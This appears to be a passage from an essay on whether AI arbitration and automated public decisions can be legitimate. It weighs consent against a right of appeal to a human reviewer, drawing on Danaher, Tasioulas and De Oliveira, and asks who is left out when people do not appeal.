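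Consent cannot justify most public decisions, because people do not choose to be taxed or prosecuted. Even when people do consent, as in arbitration, their consent covers only the parties to the dispute. If thousands of companies preferred AI arbitration and the law gradually became more rigid as a result, the change would affect people who had never agreed to it.

A right of appeal to a human is more widely available, but Danaher doubts that it would work. A reviewer who cannot understand the system would have to rely on technical experts, and power would then pass from the algorithm to them. This is a serious problem if the reviewer has to check the algorithm, but it largely disappears if the reviewer ignores the algorithm's output and decides the case again from the evidence, as a judge could in a dispute over a payslip.

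An appeal of this kind would give the losing party a person who answers for the decision in their case, which Tasioulas says an AI cannot provide. It would also meet De Oliveira's requirement for reasons that a human has written and can defend, though only from the appeal onwards. People who did not appeal would get neither. Those who knew about the appeal and decided not to use it would lose little, but those who never understood the notice, or who could not manage for months without the money, would lose more.
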